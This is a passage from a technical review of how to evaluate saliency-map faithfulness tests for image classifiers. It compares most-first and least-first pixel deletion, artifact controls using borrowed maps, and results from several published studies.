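To measure the artifact effect, researchers need a control that disturbs the network as much as the tested map does without targeting the evidence. Random deletion is a poor control because it scatters the deleted pixels more than most saliency maps do, which tends to cause more artifacts.

A better control is a borrowed map, one that the same method made for another image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the top 10% of pixels lowers the output by 0.35 with an image's own Grad-CAM map, by 0.45 with random pixels and by 0.10 with a borrowed Grad-CAM map. The image's own map lowers the output by 0.25 more than a map with the same texture, even though it scores worse than random pixels.

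### Deleting until the class changes

Grabska-Barwińska built her test around borrowed maps. She deletes more and more pixels until the network's top class changes, then calculates the share of the image's signal that she had to remove:

e = 1 − ‖xₛ‖ / ‖x‖,

where x is the original image, xₛ is the altered one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. This differs from the share of pixels. If all pixels have the same value and deletion sets them to zero, removing 4% of the signal takes about 8% of the pixels, and removing 40% takes 64%.

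A good map should give a low e in most-first order and a high e in least-first order. To correct for texture, she subtracts the value for borrowed maps:

δe = e(own map) − e(borrowed map).

She tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. Most of her maps multiply the activity in a layer by its gradient, and some add up several layers. She also included input gradients and, for VGG-16, a variant of FullGrad. Because e depends heavily on the size of the important region, she compared methods image by image with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction.

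Her supplementary charts show the results before and after the correction. Before the correction, removing about 4% of the signal, most important first, changed the predicted class for every saliency map she used. When she removed the least important first, she could remove 20% to 40% before the class changed, depending on the map.

After the correction, the two removal orders gave largely the same ranking of the maps. For maps that combined all the layers of VGG-16, using an image's own map instead of another image's map increased the amount of signal that could be removed by 15 percentage points in least-first order and decreased it by 8 points in most-first order.

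These figures imply that, with the most important pixels removed first, the class changed after about 12% of the signal was removed using a borrowed map, compared with 4% using the image's own map. The 4% result was therefore not purely an artifact. Scattered maps may have reached it more through artifacts, and smooth maps more through the loss of evidence.

The effect is smaller in most-first order partly because there is less room for improvement. If a borrowed map changes the class at 12%, even a perfect map can improve on it by at most 12 points, and the combined map improved by 8. In least-first order, at most about 40% of the signal could be removed with an image's own map, and so at most about 25% with a borrowed one, which leaves room for an improvement of at least 75 points. The uncorrected most-first results were too similar to rank the methods, but the smaller effect does not mean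 that most-first order is less informative. The uncorrected least-first results were closer to the corrected ones, though they still differed in detail.

Borrowed maps can also test combined scores such as the symmetric relevance gain. If artifacts were equal in both orders, borrowed maps would score zero on average when one order is subtracted from the other. Grabska-Barwińska found a nonzero difference on both networks, and it varied systematically between maps. Some artifacts did cancel. ResNet-50 shrinks most of its layers without pooling, which adds fine-grained patterns to some maps, and these patterns had a similar effect in both orders. She therefore recommends combining the orders where possible, but still subtracting the result for borrowed maps.

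However, some of the non-zero difference could come from real evidence. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, so a map borrowed from one photograph often highlights part of the object in another. If so, subtracting the borrowed map's result would remove some of the credit a map deserves for finding a central object.

### An upper limit on the artifact effect

Brocki and Chung reduced this centre bias by shifting each borrowed mask 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically, then used the shifted masks to estimate how much of the most-first loss could come from artifacts. They tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and replaced deleted pixels with a blur of radius 14.

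As before, F is the most-first loss and U the least-first loss, with I marking the part due to lost information and A the part due to artifacts. A superscript s marks losses measured with borrowed, shifted masks. The limit follows in four steps:

1. A borrowed mask is unrelated to the evidence in the image, so its top and bottom pixels should contain about the same amount: F_Iˢ ≈ U_Iˢ. Subtracting the two losses then leaves only artifacts: Fˢ − Uˢ ≈ F_Aˢ − U_Aˢ.
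2. If borrowed masks cause the same artifacts on average as the image's own masks, then F_A − U_A ≈ Fˢ − Uˢ.
3. Rearranging gives F_A ≈ U_A + Fˢ − Uˢ.
4. If the information loss is never negative, U_A cannot exceed U. Therefore F_A ≤ U + Fˢ − Uˢ.

The right-hand side of the last line is the limit, δ, so the information part of the most-first loss must lie between F − δ and F.

For their detailed calculation, Brocki and Chung took the least-first losses from squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest least-first loss of the methods tested. They also ignored the difference between the borrowed masks when it was negative:

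δ = U(squared SmoothGrad) + max(Fˢ − Uˢ(squared SmoothGrad), 0).

The table shows their results, with losses and limits multiplied by 100. The "share" columns divide the limit by the loss.

| Map | Loss, 20% deleted | Limit | Share | Loss, 40% deleted | Limit | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradients | 3.8 | 0.4 | 11% | 12.6 | 1.7 | 13% |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 6% | 14.8 | 1.6 | 11% |
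| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 3% | 17.3 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 4% | 16.8 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 38% | 8.1 | 3.0 | 37% |

Dividing a loss by the share of pixels deleted gives the average fall in accuracy. Over the first 20% of deletions, accuracy was on average 30 percentage points lower with SmoothGrad, and artifacts accounted for at most 1 of those points. With random deletion, accuracy was on average 10.5 points lower, and artifacts accounted for at most 4 of those points.

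At 20%, the ranges for the information loss do not overlap, so the ranking of all five maps holds even if artifacts are as large as the limit allows. At 40%, the ranges for SmoothGrad and squared SmoothGrad overlap, but the rest of the ranking is unchanged. Brocki and Chung conclude that artifacts are small enough for most-first order to rank these methods meaningfully.

### Assumptions behind the limit

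The limit can be too low if deleting the least important pixels removes evidence against the class, because the artifact loss can then exceed the measured loss. This is less likely here because Brocki and Chung ranked pixels by absolute scores, so strong evidence against the class should rank high.

The assumption that borrowed masks cause equal artifacts is harder to defend. Brocki and Chung expect it to hold because deletion artifacts, unlike adversarial changes, are not tailored to the image. But the same disturbance may do more harm on an object than on the background. With an image's own map, deleting the most important pixels first removes the object, and deleting the least important first removes the background. A shifted, borrowed mask covers some of both in either order.

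Suppose the image's own map causes an artifact loss of 1.0 in most-first order and 0.1 in least-first order, while a borrowed mask causes a loss of 0.5 in both. The difference between the two borrowed-mask losses is then zero. If the measured least-first loss is 0.2, the calculated limit is also 0.2, only a fifth of the true most-first artifact loss.

The first step is also uncertain, because the shape of a deletion affects how much information it removes. In Song and colleagues' retraining experiments, deleting a randomly placed rectangle removed far more information than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. If a borrowed mask's top pixels are scattered and its bottom pixels form solid blocks, deleting the bottom pixels will probably remove more information. The difference between the two losses would then understate the difference in artifacts, and the limit would again be too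 low. This concern is greater when squared SmoothGrad is used for every method's least-first losses, because the two masks then come from different methods.

The percentages in the table are therefore estimates and not strict limits. They also apply only to one network and one type of blur.

### Comparing a network before and after fine-tuning

Artifacts can be much larger when black pixels replace the deleted ones. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) set random pixels to zero in CIFAR-100 images and compared an ordinary ResNet with a copy they had fine-tuned on randomly masked images.

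| Network | Accuracy, no pixels deleted | 5% | 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet | 73.2% | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| Fine-tuned ResNet | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The fine-tuned network lost only 0.1 points of accuracy when 10% of the pixels were missing, so the images still contained almost all the information needed to classify them. Nearly all of the ordinary network's 31-point drop therefore looks like an artifact. The fine-tuned network might have learned to use different evidence, but deleting scattered pixels at this rate rarely hides an entire feature.

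A small vision transformer lost less accuracy, falling from 50.3% to 39.9% when 10% of the pixels were missing. The fine-tuned version stayed near 47%, but fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on intact images by about 3 points, which makes the two versions harder to compare.

For random deletion, the artifact share was close to 100% with black pixels on CIFAR-100, but at most 38% with blur on ImageNet, according to Brocki and Chung's limit. The networks and image sizes also differed, so the replacement method may not explain the whole gap. Deletion guided by a good map should have a smaller artifact share than random deletion, because it removes more evidence with the same number of pixels.

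### Maps that should score badly

Another way to check a faithfulness test is to give it maps that do not depend on the network. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared nine saliency methods with three such maps: random values, an edge detector and a soft blob at the centre of every image. The comparison used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

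Two of the 14 tests delete the most important pixels first, one by deleting pixels individually and the other by deleting patches. Both ranked the random map well on ResNet-50. None of the six faithfulness tests consistently ranked all three dummy maps low across the networks and datasets.

The random map provides the clearest evidence of a problem, because the other two maps should not always rank last. An edge detector can highlight useful details by chance, and a central blob often covers the object in an ImageNet photograph.

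The patch test gave consistent results but wrongly ranked the random map well. Its rankings of the methods remained similar when Stassin and colleagues changed the replacement, with correlations above 0.85. The pixel test was much less consistent, with some correlations below 0.2. The researchers suggest using the two deletion tests only to compare maps with similar textures, because fine-grained gradient maps usually score better than the others.

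*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) similarly reports that, with several convolutional networks and vision transformers, existing deletion tests often distinguished poorly between the maps of real saliency methods and random ones.

These studies mostly show a weakness of removing the most important pixels first. Removing the least important pixels first can also give a high score to a dummy map. With this order, Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector was among the best maps on CIFAR-10.

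### Changing only the texture

In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023) changed the texture of real maps instead of using dummy maps. They blurred maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad and retested them on ResNet-50 and VGG16 with ImageNet photographs. Blurring clearly improved the insertion scores, which are equivalent to least-first scores here because both tests used the same replacement. It made the most-first scores slightly worse.

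Blurring changed the scores in opposite directions in the two orders, which suggests that at least part of the effect comes from texture. It may also have corrected noisy rankings, as Song and colleagues' smoothing may have, but that would usually help in both orders. With ROAD in most-first order, where lower is better, blurring improved SmoothGrad's score on ResNet-50 from 0.447 to 0.185 and integrated gradients' score from 0.292 to 0.213. This fits the advantage that Song and colleagues found for smooth maps in ROAD.

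Vandersmissen and Oramas also correlated insertion and deletion scores across images, separately for each of eight saliency methods. They say they reversed scores where necessary so that both point in the same direction. The correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.72, which they take as a sign that the two tests use opposing criteria for a good map. But as with Tomsett and colleagues' results, the reason may simply be that some images are easier to disturb than others.

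### Tests with a known ranking

Zheng and colleagues checked both removal orders against a ranking they had created. They took maps from squared SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM and replaced from 0% to 100% of each map with noise, in steps of 20%. A reliable test should rank the six versions from least to most noisy.

The F-Fidelity paper compared three tests: ordinary deletion, which sets pixels to zero; retraining, as in ROAR; and F-Fidelity itself. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network on images with up to 10% of their pixels randomly masked. It then deletes a random half of the pixels selected by the map, but never more than 10% of the image, and averages the results of 50 random draws.

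The table gives the rank correlation between each test's order and the correct order for the ResNet, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). The least-first column applies to all three tests.

| Maps and images | Ordinary, most-first | Retrained, most-first | F-Fidelity, most-first | Least-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
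| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Least-first order recovered the correct ranking every time. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary most-first deletion almost reversed it.

Noise makes a map more scattered as well as less accurate, and removing scattered pixels creates more artifacts. In least-first order, the extra artifacts and the loss of accuracy both worsen the score, so the test could recover the correct ranking even if it measured only artifacts. In most-first order, the extra artifacts improve the scores of noisier maps, which makes the correct ranking harder to recover. Grad-CAM maps start out smooth, so noise changes their texture most, which may explain the reversal on CIFAR-100.

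The retraining results are harder to explain. Song and colleagues' work suggests that retraining favours compact maps when the most important pixels are removed first, which should have helped the intact Grad-CAM maps. Zheng and colleagues suggest that information leaked through the masks or that the retrained networks did not converge properly.

Least-first order sometimes did worse than most-first order on data other than images. With a recurrent network and recordings of mechanical faults, the ranking from ordinary deletion had a correlation of 0.98 with the correct ranking in most-first order but only 0.22 in least-first order. F-Fidelity raised these correlations to 1.00 and 0.86.

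*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also degrades explanations to create a known ranking. It argues that changing the data would change the true explanation and make the correct ranking uncertain. This is a good reason to leave the data alone, but a test of saliency maps should also preserve their texture. Mixing each map with a borrowed one from the same method would preserve texture better than mixing it with noise.

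Even without artifacts, neither order necessarily penalises a map for highlighting too much. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) compares two masks for one image from Synthetic-MNIST. The pixels in either mask were enough for a correct prediction, but the second mask also covered features the network clearly did not use. Both masks had a deletion score of 0.118, and the second had a slightly better insertion score, 0.986 against 0.981.

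The most direct check would be to plant evidence in the images, confirm that the network relies on it, and compare the results of both removal orders against it. No published image study appears to have done this. The correct explanation was known for the white circles in *Learn to Rank* and for Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, but neither study used that knowledge to compare the two orders.
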